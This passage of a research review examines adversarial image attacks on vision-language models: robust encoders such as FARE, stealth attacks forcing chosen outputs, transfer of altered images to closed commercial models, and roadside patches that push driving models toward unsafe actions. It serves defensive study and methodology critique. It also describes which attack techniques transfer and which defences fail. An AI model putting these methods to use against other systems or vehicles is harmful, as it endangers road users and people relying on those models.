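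CLIP also becomes less accurate at matching images with class names. Its average accuracy over 13 datasets falls from 73.1% to 61.1%, but the losses vary widely. Accuracy falls from 77.9% to 63.8% on car models, and from 62.6% to 18.3% on land use in satellite images. FARE trained the encoder to preserve CLIP's output only on ImageNet photographs, which probably explains the large loss on satellite images. This is also a reason to measure the loss on vehicle camera frames before using such an encoder in a vehicle. Training at 2/255 reduces most of the losses but gives weaker protection.

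### Tracing the transfer to the encoder

Images altered to attack OpenFlamingo also work against LLaVA, and vice versa. Schlarmann and colleagues tested the same images on versions of both models with a repaired encoder. The table shows caption scores at ε = 4/255.

| Images computed on | Given to | Original CLIP inside | FARE (4/255) inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | OpenFlamingo | 1.1 | 79.9 |
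| OpenFlamingo | LLaVA | 25.5 | 108.8 |
| LLaVA | OpenFlamingo | 8.3 | 75.7 |
| LLaVA | LLaVA | 3.1 | 105.3 |

Adversarial images computed on LLaVA sharply lower the scores of OpenFlamingo, which has a different language model. They do not visibly harm LLaVA once it has the FARE encoder, even though its projector and language model are the ones used to compute the images. For these images, sharing the encoder therefore mattered more than sharing the rest of the model. The scores in the last column are slightly higher than the repaired models' scores on unaltered images, probably because the attacked images are a sample of 500.

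This comparison has one weakness. The FARE encoder may resist the images because it resists small changes of any kind, not because its weights differ from the original's. A better control would use a fragile model and vary where the images come from.

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) built several versions of LLaVA with the same language model but different encoders. The version with the original CLIP encoder scored 126.5 when captioning unaltered images. They then gave it images that had been altered, at a strength of 4/255, to attack one of the versions. Images made to attack the version with AdvXL-H, an encoder not derived from CLIP, lowered the score only to 123.1. Images made to attack the version with FARE, which is derived from CLIP, lowered it to 88.8, and images made to attack the CLIP version itself lowered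 it to 3.0.

The images did more damage when the two encoders were more closely related, while the language model stayed the same. Sharing a language model did little to help the images transfer. Schlarmann and colleagues pointed out that a shared encoder could expose even closed models to attack.

### Are stealth attacks "no longer possible"?

In a stealth attack, a photograph that looks ordinary to the user makes the model produce a sentence the attacker chose. Schlarmann and colleagues claimed that replacing CLIP with their encoder makes these attacks "no longer possible". They based this on six target sentences, including false medical and financial advice, each tried on 25 images. They counted an attack as successful only if the model's output contained the exact target sentence.

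With the original encoder, LLaVA produced the target sentence in all 150 trials at both limits on the image changes, 2/255 and 4/255. For example, when given an altered picture of a yellow train, its output was an instruction to sell stocks. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA never produced the target sentence at either limit, and it described the train. With the FARE encoder trained at 2/255, it produced the target sentence in 3 of 150 trials at the larger limit.

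No successes in 150 trials is impressive, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%. The measured rate also depends on how hard the attacker searches. When the researchers used a much shorter search on the *original* encoder at 2/255, the success rate fell from 100% to 59.3%, so a weak test can make even an undefended model look partly protected.

It is also easier to stop an attacker from making the model output a chosen sentence than to keep the model's descriptions correct under attack. An attacker who only wants the model to be wrong can still reduce the repaired LLaVA's caption score from 102.4 to 40.9. In a car, a model that overlooks a pedestrian is dangerous even if the attacker did not choose its exact words.

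Protection weakens further as the permitted changes grow. In another test, researchers paired altered images with 40 harmful requests and counted how often LLaVA complied:

| Limit on the alteration | Original CLIP | FARE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary image) | 12 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 |

FARE removed more than 80% of the extra compliance at 16/255 and 32/255, but only 58% at 64/255. It did not reduce LLaVA's compliance with harmful requests when the image was ordinary, a problem that the encoder cannot be expected to fix. Schlarmann and colleagues called this test preliminary and warned that it might overestimate robustness.

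Malik and colleagues ran a similar version of the stealth test with 25 images and three target sentences. FARE partly resisted the attacks at 4/255, but the attacks largely succeeded at 8/255. This was not an exact repetition, because their FARE encoder was a new version trained for images 336 pixels wide. The results still show that the claim "no longer possible" does not hold in general.

The narrower claim about changes too small to notice is better supported. At 8/255, colour values change by up to 3.1% of their range, and an attentive user might already notice changes at 4/255. But a change that people can see is little safer in a driving system, where nobody inspects the camera frames before the model uses them.

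The most damaging untargeted attack in the 2026 study was essentially the 2024 procedure with twice the limit, so a better method was not the main reason later attacks succeeded. It lowered FARE's caption score to 17.9, whereas a simpler attack at the same limit left it at 48.6. Anyone comparing robust encoders therefore has to check that the attacks used equally strong methods as well as the same limit.

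### Encoders that learned from altered images at scale

Several methods followed FARE in fine-tuning a finished CLIP encoder. Sim-CLIP (2024), by Hossain and Imteaj, trains the encoder to give similar vectors to an image and its altered copy, again without labels. SLADE (2025), by the same two researchers, aims to stabilise both fine local detail and the content of the whole image. Malik and colleagues did not test SLADE, but they found that Sim-CLIP performed about as well as FARE. They also tested AdPO (2025), which trains the encoder to favour correct outputs over wrong ones. It did better than FARE but was also weak under the strongest attacks.

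These methods all have to keep the new encoder's vectors close to CLIP's old ones so that it fits an existing LVLM, and Malik and colleagues argue that this limits how robust the encoder can become. They instead took encoders that had learned from altered images during large-scale training, then trained LLaVA's projector and language model to work with them.

The table gives results for some of these versions of LLaVA. "Attacked" means the strongest untargeted attack, at 8/255.

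| Encoder | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | Text in images, unaltered (%) | Text in images, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.3 | 1.6 | 42.9 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 108.7 | 17.9 | 31.0 | 5.7 |
| Sim-CLIP | 106.8 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 4.7 |
| ViT-B/16, altered ImageNet photographs only | 77.3 | 11.3 | 9.8 | 1.2 |
| AdvXL-G | 108.4 | 45.3 | 22.6 | 9.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | 53.1 | 39.0 | 16.4 |
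| AdvXLCLIP-H | 122.7 | 57.2 | 42.3 | 17.8 |

The AdvXLCLIP encoders learned by matching altered images from the web with their captions. AdvXL-G had similar training followed by fine-tuning on ImageNet. AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as CLIP ViT-L/14, so its advantage cannot come from a bigger network. Its caption score on unaltered photographs is almost equal to the original CLIP's, which suggests that a large loss of clean accuracy is not an unavoidable price for robustness. (Different training images may also have helped it.)

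AdvXLCLIP-L was trained by CLIP's own method of matching images with captions, so that method does not by itself make an encoder fragile. CLIP's fragility more likely comes from the absence of altered images in its original training. Captions still seem useful for a robust encoder, since the ViT-B/16 network trained only on ImageNet did poorly. But that network is also smaller and had far less training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of captions.

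In another comparison, Malik and colleagues fully fine-tuned the language model in the same way with FARE and with AdvXL-G. Under a simpler attack at 8/255, FARE scored 46.7 on COCO captions and AdvXL-G scored 75.6, so retraining LLaVA does not by itself explain the improvement over FARE.

Robust CLIP also tested freezing the original CLIP encoder and training only the projector and language model to handle altered images. The average caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 on ordinary photographs and was still zero under the strongest attack, because these parts could not learn to correct the encoder's false output. With AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder, the same training raised the caption score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and accuracy on questions from 25.9% to 30.2%.

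Under the strongest attack, FARE's average caption score was 13.0. Switching to the better encoder added 28.6 points, while hardening the rest of the model added only 1.9. So most of the repairable captioning failure that remained after FARE came from the encoder, although the gain on questions shows that the language side contributes too.

Adding a robust encoder alongside CLIP does not make the model robust. Under the simpler attack at 8/255, LLaVA scored 75.6 on captions with AdvXL-G alone but 10.9 with AdvXL-G and CLIP together, close to the 8.4 it scored with CLIP alone. Mixing encoders can help a model detect details that CLIP misses, as the MMVP experiments showed, but an attacker can still exploit the weaker encoder.

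A defence that needs less computation adds random noise to the image before the encoder processes it. In LLaVA with the original CLIP, this raised performance under attack from near zero to about the level of robust models, with little loss on ordinary images. The noise seems to undo part of the damage inside the encoder, since it raised the cosine similarity between the vectors for an attacked image and the original from 0.53 to 0.71. Malik and colleagues caution that it does not protect against attackers who know everything about the defence and adapt to it.

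### Robust encoders on driving scenes

*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles with Vision-Language Models* (Fime, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIP, TeCoA, FARE and Sim-CLIP on several driving datasets. The models described the scene under attacks meant to force a chosen output and attacks meant only to cause errors. Sim-CLIP was the most robust and kept its accuracy high.

Hossain and Imteaj developed Sim-CLIP and are two of the five researchers who made this comparison, so an independent repetition would be valuable. Malik and colleagues found no clear winner in their general tests. FARE did better on both captioning collections and on reading text, while Sim-CLIP did better on two other sets of questions. Sim-CLIP may have an advantage on driving images, but it is unlikely to matter much compared with the gap between either method and AdvXLCLIP.

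The task is also quite different from driving. A better description of a street scene doesn't show that a planner would receive better advice, or that a model that produces the driving path directly would stay in its lane.

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *On the Natural Robustness of Vision-Language Models Against Visual Perception Attacks*, argue for leaving out adversarial training. They object that it often lowers accuracy on normal images and fails against new kinds of attack. They claim that vision-language models fine-tuned for vehicle tasks already resist attacks they weren't trained on. FARE's results partly support both objections, but AdvXLCLIP-L's results weaken the first.

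Natural robustness is easy to overestimate unless the attacker computes the adversarial images on the model being tested. The images from AdvXL-H barely lowered the score of LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder, so the model would have looked robust if Malik and colleagues had used only those images.

Dolphins would be a good driving model for a proper swap test because, like OpenFlamingo, it is built mainly from a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder, cross-attention and MPT-7B. If its encoder still has OpenAI's weights, researchers could replace it with a FARE encoder trained for the right image size and leave everything else unchanged. They would first need to check performance on ordinary driving, particularly road signs, since FARE lowered LLaVA's reading score by a quarter. They would also need to test adversarial patches separately, because training against tiny changes to every pixel does not guarantee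 protection against large changes to a few pixels.

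## Altered images that carry over from open encoders to commercial models

Schlarmann and colleagues computed their altered images with full access to the model under attack. A manufacturer can deny attackers that access by keeping the weights and even the name of its encoder secret. Secrecy protects its vehicles only if images computed on other encoders fail to mislead the secret one. Altered images carried over between OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, but those two models contain the same CLIP encoder.

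Commercial models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini are a harder test because their developers keep the weights private, so an outsider can only send an image and read the reply.

### Five closed models

In August 2026, Jia, Qin and colleagues tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash (*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*). They altered each source photograph so that several open encoders gave it vectors similar to those of an unrelated target photograph, then sent the altered photographs to the closed models.

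The test used 1,000 pairs of source and target photographs and allowed each colour value to change by up to 6.3% of its range (ε = 16/255). This is four times the limit at which Schlarmann and colleagues thought an attentive user might notice the changes. The altered images still look like the source photographs, but the changes should not be described as imperceptible.

Each closed model described the altered image and the target photograph, using at most 25 words for each. GPT-4o then received the two descriptions, without the images, and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.5 counted as a successful attack.

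| Closed model | Success, % | Average similarity | Success of the better of two earlier attacks, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7 | 0.471 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6 | 0.492 | 29.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4 | 0.509 | 32.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6 | 0.592 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2 | 0.647 | 71.3 |
| Mean | 66.7 | 0.542 | 45.4 |

With 1,000 pairs, the sampling error on each success rate is about three percentage points either way, so the gap between GPT-5.6 and the other two models is unlikely to be due to sampling error. But much of GPT-5.6's apparent resistance to the earlier attacks disappeared under the improved attack.

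Chance matches between unrelated photographs cannot explain these results. On six slightly older closed models, with the same pairs and the same judge, the two weakest methods compared succeeded in 0.1% and 0.6% of cases, while the new attack averaged 75.0%. The pairs on which it succeeded were also hardly more alike before alteration than those on which it failed (average CLIP similarity 0.475 versus 0.466).

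Newer versions are not consistently more resistant to altered images. The attack success rate fell from 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% on Opus 5, but rose from 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% on 3.7 Flash. On this evidence, keeping a model's details secret is weak protection by itself.

### What counts as a success

The 66.7% figure depends heavily on the threshold of 0.5. The judge is instructed to ignore fine details and to give 0.3 to 0.5 when two descriptions share only a common theme, 0.5 to 0.7 when they describe the same subject but differ in perspective or leave things out, and 0.8 to 0.9 when they describe the same subject and are closely related.

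Suppose the source photograph shows an empty road and the target shows passengers getting off a red bus. The model might describe the altered image in any of these ways (the scores are invented):

| Description of the altered image | Score | Success at 0.5? | Success at 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Passengers step off a red bus at a stop" | 0.95 | yes | yes |
| "A bus stands on a city street" | 0.6 | yes | no |
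| "A lorry is parked in a town" | 0.35 | no | no |
| "An empty road runs through fields" | 0.0 | no | no |

A high threshold measures how precisely the attacker controls the description. That precision matters less for a planner, because the bus and the lorry are both obstacles that do not exist. Even at a threshold of 0.5, the success rate does not count the lorry, so it can understate how often the model is wrong about the road.

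Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, showed in May how much the threshold matters. They used a different attack with much the same test design, and scored its results at five thresholds. These are the percentages of successes on four closed models:

| Closed model | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
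|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 81.4 | 73.7 | 54.3 | 20.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8 | 40.8 | 31.8 | 17.7 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 70.2 | 50.5 | 41.3 | 25.5 | 7.9 |
| Claude 4.7 | 76.5 | 60.0 | 49.6 | 30.7 | 9.5 |

On GPT-5.4, a third of the attack's successes no longer count when the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6. At 0.8, the three newer models have success rates of about 18% to 31%. The attack and the models' answers are the same in every column.

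Success rates for the newest models would probably fall in a similar way. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate and average similarity are close to those of GPT-5.4 in the May study, and Claude Opus 5's are close to those of Claude 4.7. If the scores are also spread similarly, the success rate at a threshold of 0.8 would be roughly 18% for Sol and 31% for Opus 5. The short descriptions probably also help the attacker, because 25 words leave little room for details that would reveal a difference.

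The measurements seem to be repeatable. Jia and colleagues report that an older attack, M-Attack-v2, succeeded on GPT-5.4 in 38.3% of cases, and Wang and colleagues report 36.9%. Jia worked on both studies, but *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group, reports 37.9%. The set-ups differed slightly. This agreement does not show that GPT-4o's threshold of 0.5 matches what people would call the same subject. Testing that would require people to rate a sample of descriptions.

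### A purchase instead of a description

A test can ask the model to make a choice instead of using the similarity score. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) used 200 shopping scenarios, each with a screenshot of a cheap item and an expensive one. An attack succeeded if the model, told to buy the cheapest item, selected the expensive one. The attacks altered only the expensive item's picture, within 8/255, and left the prices readable.

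Qian and Kang altered pictures using two open LVLMs and tested them on three commercial models. GPT-4o chose wrongly 41% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro 39% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 35%, compared with 2% for each model on unaltered pictures. When Qian and Kang used only one open model to alter the pictures, the rates were 13%, 11% and 9%, respectively.

These closed models are now old, and the attacker knew the screen layout, which made the test easier than attacking a real shop. Still, the result shows that a transferred image can change what a model does as well as how it describes a picture. The effect on actions is closer to the risk in a vehicle, where a planner may act on the model's advice.

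### Common weights or similar features

The transfer to closed models has two plausible explanations. A closed model may contain a public encoder, perhaps with some further training, in which case the attacker has in effect computed the images on the model's own weights. Or encoders that different companies trained separately may have learned similar features from similar photographs and captions, and therefore make similar mistakes.

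If shared weights are the cause, a manufacturer could remove the problem by training a new encoder from scratch. But if the cause is that different encoders learn similar features, the new encoder could have the same weakness even if nobody outside the company has seen its weights.

Open models provide some evidence, since their encoders are better documented. Yuan and colleagues computed altered images using three CLIP encoders and tested the images on six open LVLMs, whose encoders they describe as CLIP-style, SigLIP-type or from another family, AIMv2. They counted scores above 0.5 as successes.

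| Open model | Success, % |
|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 77.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 57.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28.0 |

Qwen3-VL's encoder started from SigLIP 2 weights, which Google trained separately from the three CLIP encoders, so a high transfer rate does not require shared weights. Gemma 3's encoder is also a SigLIP from Google, but Gemma 3 has by far the lowest rate in the table. The encoder family therefore predicts little about the transfer rate.

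Gemma 3's low score may come from how it handles images. It enlarges the source photographs from 224 to 896 pixels wide and later merges patch vectors. Either step could weaken an alteration computed for smaller images, though Yuan and colleagues' main results do not isolate the effect. The true transfer rate may be even lower than 28%, because the judge probably rates Gemma's descriptions as alike more often than those of the other open models. Four weak attacks that succeeded at most 2% of the time on those models scored 9% to 16% on Gemma.

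Attackers seem to gain more precise control when the target model's encoder is closely related to the encoders used in the attack. Wang and colleagues tested the original M-Attack, which uses only CLIP encoders, on six open LVLMs. One of them, LLaVA-1.6, contains an OpenAI CLIP encoder that was trained on the same captioned images as two of the attack's encoders but has different weights. At a threshold of 0.5, the attack succeeded in 66.6% of cases on LLaVA-1.6 and in 43.1% to 63.1% on the other five models. At the stricter threshold of 0.8, it succeeded in 31.1% of cases on LLaVA-1.6 and in 10.7% to 14.8% on the others.

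On this test, many encoders mistake the general subject of an altered image, while an encoder closely related to the attacker's also reproduces the details. That fits the idea that similar training data leads to similar mistakes. But LLaVA-1.6 may also write plainer descriptions than the newer models, and plain descriptions match more easily.

The strongest attacks don't rely on CLIP alone, so their success is harder to attribute to CLIP-type encoders in particular. Jia and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also used DINOv2, which was trained without captions, and the encoder of InternVL3-1B, a small open LVLM. Adding these two encoders to M-Attack raised its average success on the six open models from 56.3% to 68.1%. Success rose most on InternVL3 78B, a larger model from the same family as InternVL3-1B, from 43.1% to 66.1%. No other model's success rate rose by more than 11.4 points.

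This again suggests that related encoders share weaknesses. It doesn't show how much DINOv2 contributed, because both encoders were added at the same time. If DINOv2 accounts for part of the gain, some of the shared weakness comes from training on photographs in general rather than from training with captions.

Even without this help, images altered using only CLIP encoders transfer considerably to closed models. Yuan and colleagues' CLIP-only images succeeded in 44.5% of cases on GPT-5.4, 50.8% on Gemini 3 Flash and 76.8% on Claude Opus 4.6. Claude's high rate does not prove that it contains CLIP, because Qwen3-VL had a similar rate with an encoder descended from SigLIP 2.

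### An experiment that could decide

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need encoders with a known relationship to one another. They could train encoder A, then make three others to compare with it:

- B starts from A's weights and receives further training.
- C has the same design and training images as A but starts from new random weights.
- D also starts from new random weights and learns from a set of images that has none in common with A's.

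The researchers would build an LVLM around each encoder, using the same language model and training recipe. They would compute altered images using only A and test them on the models built with B, C and D. If only B's model failed, shared weights would be the cause. If C's model also failed but D's did not, the cause would be the training data. If all three failed about equally, the cause would have to be something else they share, such as the network design, the training task or the general nature of photographs. The researchers would need several copies of each encoder, because a single training run can produce an unusually fragile or robust one.

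Nobody outside the company that built a closed model can run this experiment on it, but images computed on one encoder at a time give some evidence about whether the model contains that encoder. When Yuan and colleagues used only CLIP ViT-B/16 instead of three encoders, the success rate fell to 6.0% on GPT-5.4, 14.0% on Gemini and 23.0% on Claude. The images should have worked much better on a model that contained that encoder unchanged. The result does not rule out other public encoders, or a version of this one that the company has trained much further.

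A manufacturer can test its own system more directly by computing altered images on the public encoder from which its own was derived, computing others on unrelated encoders, and comparing how much each set degrades the system's performance. If the images from the original encoder do far more damage, the company's further training has not removed the inherited weakness.

### Where the weakness lies inside the encoder

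Letting the language model reason before it answers makes little difference to the attack's success. With reasoning switched on, the success rate of Yuan and colleagues' attack went from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4, from 50.8% to 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash, and from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6. They infer that the attack corrupts what the model perceives before reasoning begins. However, the models were only asked to describe the image, which gave them little reason to doubt it. Reasoning might help more if they were asked whether the image was consistent with other evidence.

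Studies that remove one part of an attack at a time give a more specific location. Wang and colleagues found that the encoder's middle layers matter a great deal. Their full attack uses vectors from these layers as well as the final one, and leaving out the middle layers lowered average success on five models from 81.4% to 62.8%. The effect differed greatly between models:

| Model | Full attack, % | Without the middle layers, % |
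|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 94 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 92 | 77 |
| Claude 4.6 | 76 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 76 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69 | 36 |

The final layer alone was nearly enough to mislead LLaVA-1.6, whose CLIP encoder is closely related to those used for the attack. Against GPT-5.4, the middle layers accounted for almost half of the successes. Encoders may resemble each other more in their middle layers than in their last, where each adapts to its own training task. The experiment used only 100 image pairs, but a drop of 33 points is too large to be noise.

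Patch vectors matter too. On six closed models, Jia and colleagues' attack fell from 85.5% to 69.2% when they matched only the vectors that summarise the whole image and ignored the patches. A manufacturer could therefore overestimate its encoder's safety by checking only whether the summary vector stays stable. (These rates come from a set of 100 pairs that was easier than average, since the full attack scored 75.0% on all 1,000. The difference between the two versions is more informative than either rate.)

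This evidence places the weakness in the open encoders used to compute the altered images. The closed models may fail at a different point, and finding it would require access to their internal vectors.

### What limits the transfer

The attacker's choice of encoders is the clearest limit on transfer. Images made to mislead several encoders at once depend more on what the encoders have in common than images fitted to one encoder, which exploit its peculiarities. This may also explain why Malik and colleagues' AdvXL-H images barely harmed a CLIP-based LLaVA.

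Processing the image before it reaches the encoder removes some of the alteration, but many attacks still succeed. On the same easy set of 100 pairs, JPEG compression lowered the average success rate of Jia and colleagues' attack on six closed models from 85.5% to 80.3%. The most effective of the six methods they tried, a network called DISCO that cleans images, lowered it to 58.7%. On four open models, JPEG compression lowered the success rate of Wang and colleagues' attack from 88.6% to 70.1%, and DiffPure, which adds noise and then reconstructs the image, lowered it to 42.7%.

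Qian and Kang combined a robust encoder with a step that verifies the agent's choice before it acts. This reduced the attack success rate further, to below 10% in their shopping test, with some loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. Robust encoders alone helped only partially. A verification step is most useful when it uses information that the altered image cannot affect, such as a distance measurement from another sensor in a vehicle.

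The content of the photographs also affects whether an attack succeeds. Wang and colleagues show their attack failing when the target contains dense text and the source has strong black-and-white patterns. They say this is because such a target has no clear layout to imitate and the source's pattern is hard to override.

All these attacks edit the image file, which is their most important limitation for driving. Transfer between driving models therefore has to be tested with patterns that a camera can photograph.

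## Roadside patches tested on three driving models

An adversarial patch at the roadside appears in a driving model's camera at changing distances and angles, and fills only a small part of each frame. Fernandez and colleagues used the CARLA driving simulator to test whether such patches can still mislead Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD under these conditions. One of their two studies compares how strongly patches affect each model. The other tests transfer, meaning whether a patch computed on one model also works on the other two.

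### A crosswalk and a highway

In one scene, the car approaches a crosswalk at 30 km/h while a pedestrian is crossing, and the attack is meant to make the model recommend accelerating. In the other, the car travels at 85 km/h in the right-hand lane of a highway, beside a concrete barrier, and the attack is meant to make the model recommend turning right. The patches appear on roadside advertising displays. The researchers computed them using only the models' answers, not their weights.

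They sampled a frame every half second and asked the model to describe the scene and recommend an action. The attack success rate is the share of frames in which the model recommended the unsafe action. The table gives both studies' rates for patches tested on the model they targeted, and the share of unsafe recommendations without a patch.

| Model | No patch, % | Crosswalk, comparison study, % | Crosswalk, transfer study, % | Highway, comparison study, % | Highway, transfer study, % |
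|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 79.2 | 78.3 |
| OmniDrive | 5.1 | 71.8 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 85.7 |
| LeapVAD | 6.3 | 68.4 | 71.7 | 81.7 | 73.9 |

Across both scenes, the rates in the comparison study were 73.5% to 76.0%, at least 12 times the rates without a patch. Dolphins' answers clearly depended on the image here, although on DriveBench it had done about as well with a black image as with a real one.

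Neither study reports a run with an ordinary advertisement or a random pattern on the display, so some of the effect could come from any large, bright picture beside the road. The gap is probably too big for that to explain all of it, but only a control run like these would show how much the computed pattern contributed.

Both papers measure recommendations on frames from recorded approaches, although they call their tests closed-loop. They report no collisions or changed paths, so the results show wrong advice but not its effect on a vehicle's movement.

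### How far to trust the rates

The transfer study made five runs of 8 to 12 frames per scene, so each rate is based on about 50 frames. If the frames were independent, a rate of 75% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. The real margin is wider because errors persisted over many consecutive frames, which means the frames were not independent.

The two studies also disagree by about this much. OmniDrive's crosswalk rate is 71.8% in one and 84.4% in the other, and LeapVAD has the highest highway rate in one and the lowest in the other. The comparison study mentions only Dolphins when explaining how the patches were computed. If the researchers used patches computed on Dolphins for all three models, that could explain OmniDrive's lower rates in that study, but not LeapVAD's higher highway rate. It is safer to conclude that all three models are vulnerable than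 to rank them.

The comparison study attributes many of the differences in results to how each model connects vision and language. It suggests, for example, that OmniDrive's projector limits the patches' effect by acting as a bottleneck, and that LeapVAD benefits from explicitly picking out critical objects. These explanations are plausible, but the models also differ in encoder, language model and training, and the researchers did not change one part at a time.

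### Objects that disappear and objects that do not

The patches also changed the scene descriptions. At the crosswalk, Dolphins' descriptions included the pedestrian in 92.3% of frames without a patch and 21.2% with one. The rate fell from 89.7% to 34.8% for OmniDrive and from 94.6% to 48.2% for LeapVAD. Fernandez and colleagues counted these mentions by searching for words such as "pedestrian" and "crossing". This search would also count "no pedestrian ahead", so the models may have missed the pedestrian even more often.

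On the highway, the models' outputs often mentioned the barrier and still recommended turning towards it. With a patch in view, OmniDrive's outputs recommended the turn in 75.6% of frames and mentioned a barrier in 58.3%. These shares add up to 133.9%, so both must have occurred in at least 33.9% of frames. The same calculation gives minimums of 33.8% for LeapVAD and 27.1% for Dolphins.

In those frames, the encoder's output probably included the barrier, and the recommendation was wrong for some other reason. The error could still have come from the encoder if the patch made it encode something false, such as an exit on the right. But lost detail cannot fully explain the wrong recommendations, and a safety check that tests only whether the model has detected the barrier would miss these cases.

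### Dividing by the wrong number

To measure transfer, Fernandez and colleagues divided a patch's success rate on another model by its success rate on the model it was computed on:

$$T_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ii}}$$

Here A_ij is the success rate on model j of a patch computed on model i. A result of 1 means the patch works as well on the other model as on the one it was computed on. For the crosswalk, the formula reproduces all but one of the printed values.

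| Patch computed on | Tested on | Success, % | Printed transfer rate | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | OmniDrive | 58.3 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Dolphins | LeapVAD | 62.1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| OmniDrive | Dolphins | 61.7 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| OmniDrive | LeapVAD | 68.5 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| LeapVAD | Dolphins | 65.2 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| LeapVAD | OmniDrive | 72.1 | 0.85 | 1.01 |

LeapVAD's patch succeeded in 71.7% of frames on LeapVAD and 72.1% on OmniDrive, so its transfer rate to OmniDrive is 72.1/71.7, or 1.01. The paper prints 0.85, which is 72.1 divided by 84.4, the success rate of OmniDrive's own patch on OmniDrive. The highway results contain the same error, with 0.87 printed where the rate should be 74.3/73.9, also 1.01.

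The correction changes two of the paper's conclusions. One is that OmniDrive's encoder partly protects it from patches computed on other models. OmniDrive's average incoming transfer rate at the crosswalk rises from 0.81 to 0.89, the highest of the three models, compared with 0.82 for Dolphins and 0.81 for LeapVAD. On the highway it rises from 0.83 to 0.90, also the highest.

The paper also concludes that patches transfer best between Dolphins and LeapVAD, which it groups together as CLIP-based. At the crosswalk, however, the corrected rate averaged over both directions is higher for OmniDrive and LeapVAD (0.91) than for Dolphins and LeapVAD (0.86). It is lowest for Dolphins and OmniDrive (0.75).

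Dividing by the target's own rate would also be reasonable if the paper did it throughout, because it would show how much an attacker loses by not knowing which model the car uses. OmniDrive would then have the lowest average incoming rate, 0.77, because patches made for it work so well. But OmniDrive and LeapVAD would still be the pair with the most transfer, at 0.90 compared with 0.86 for Dolphins and LeapVAD.

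The plain success rates do not depend on a choice of denominator. Patches computed on other models succeeded in an average of 63.5% of frames on Dolphins, 65.2% on OmniDrive and 65.3% on LeapVAD. With about 50 frames per measurement, these averages are too close to distinguish. Patches often carry over between the three models, but the data give no good reason to think that any pair is special.

### Is the shared encoder responsible?

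Fernandez and colleagues conclude that the vision encoder is the main cause of transfer between models. The transfer rates don't support this without the stronger link between Dolphins and LeapVAD. The three models are also a poor test of it, because the papers make the encoder's training clear only for Dolphins.

If OmniDrive contains an EVA-CLIP encoder, it is also CLIP-type and cannot serve as a control. If its encoder was trained without a contrastive objective, the high transfer between OmniDrive and LeapVAD would be evidence against the idea that transfer depends on contrastive training. A proper test would add a driving model known to use a non-contrastive encoder, such as DINOv2, with the same language model and driving data.

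The transfer study also attributes 79.2% of Dolphins' vulnerability, 81.5% of OmniDrive's and 76.8% of LeapVAD's to the vision encoder, but gives no method for calculating these shares. Measuring them would require an experiment that changes the encoder separately from the rest of the model, as Schlarmann and colleagues did with FARE. Without such an experiment, the percentages are not evidence of an inherited weakness.

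Two earlier studies provide some evidence on the same question. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used five image-text models to alter driving images, then gave the altered images to Dolphins. With unaltered images, Dolphins scored 44.9 on a set of driving questions.

| Model used to alter the images | Dolphins' score |
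|---|---|
| CLIP | 34.7 |
| BLIP | 34.7 |
| CoCa | 35.1 |
| ALBEF | 39.9 |
| VLMo | 41.5 |

Images altered using CLIP did not do clearly more harm than those altered using BLIP, as they should have if Dolphins failed mainly because it shares an encoder with the attacker. The paper doesn't specify which version of CLIP it used, though, and an exact match with Dolphins' encoder might have done more harm. All five models were trained on images paired with text, so the result also doesn't show whether that kind of training matters.

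Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, found much weaker transfer between driving models. Dolphins' score fell by 9.6 points on images altered using Dolphins, but by only 3.1 on images altered using DriveLM, another driving model. DriveLM's score fell by 17.0 points on images altered using DriveLM and by 7.5 on those altered using Dolphins. Transferred images thus had about a third of the effect of same-model images for Dolphins and 44% for DriveLM. The study made small digital changes to whole images and scored answer quality, so its figures are not directly comparable with the patch results. Still, they are a reason not to treat transfer rates above 0.7 as normal for driving models.

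### A camouflaged car

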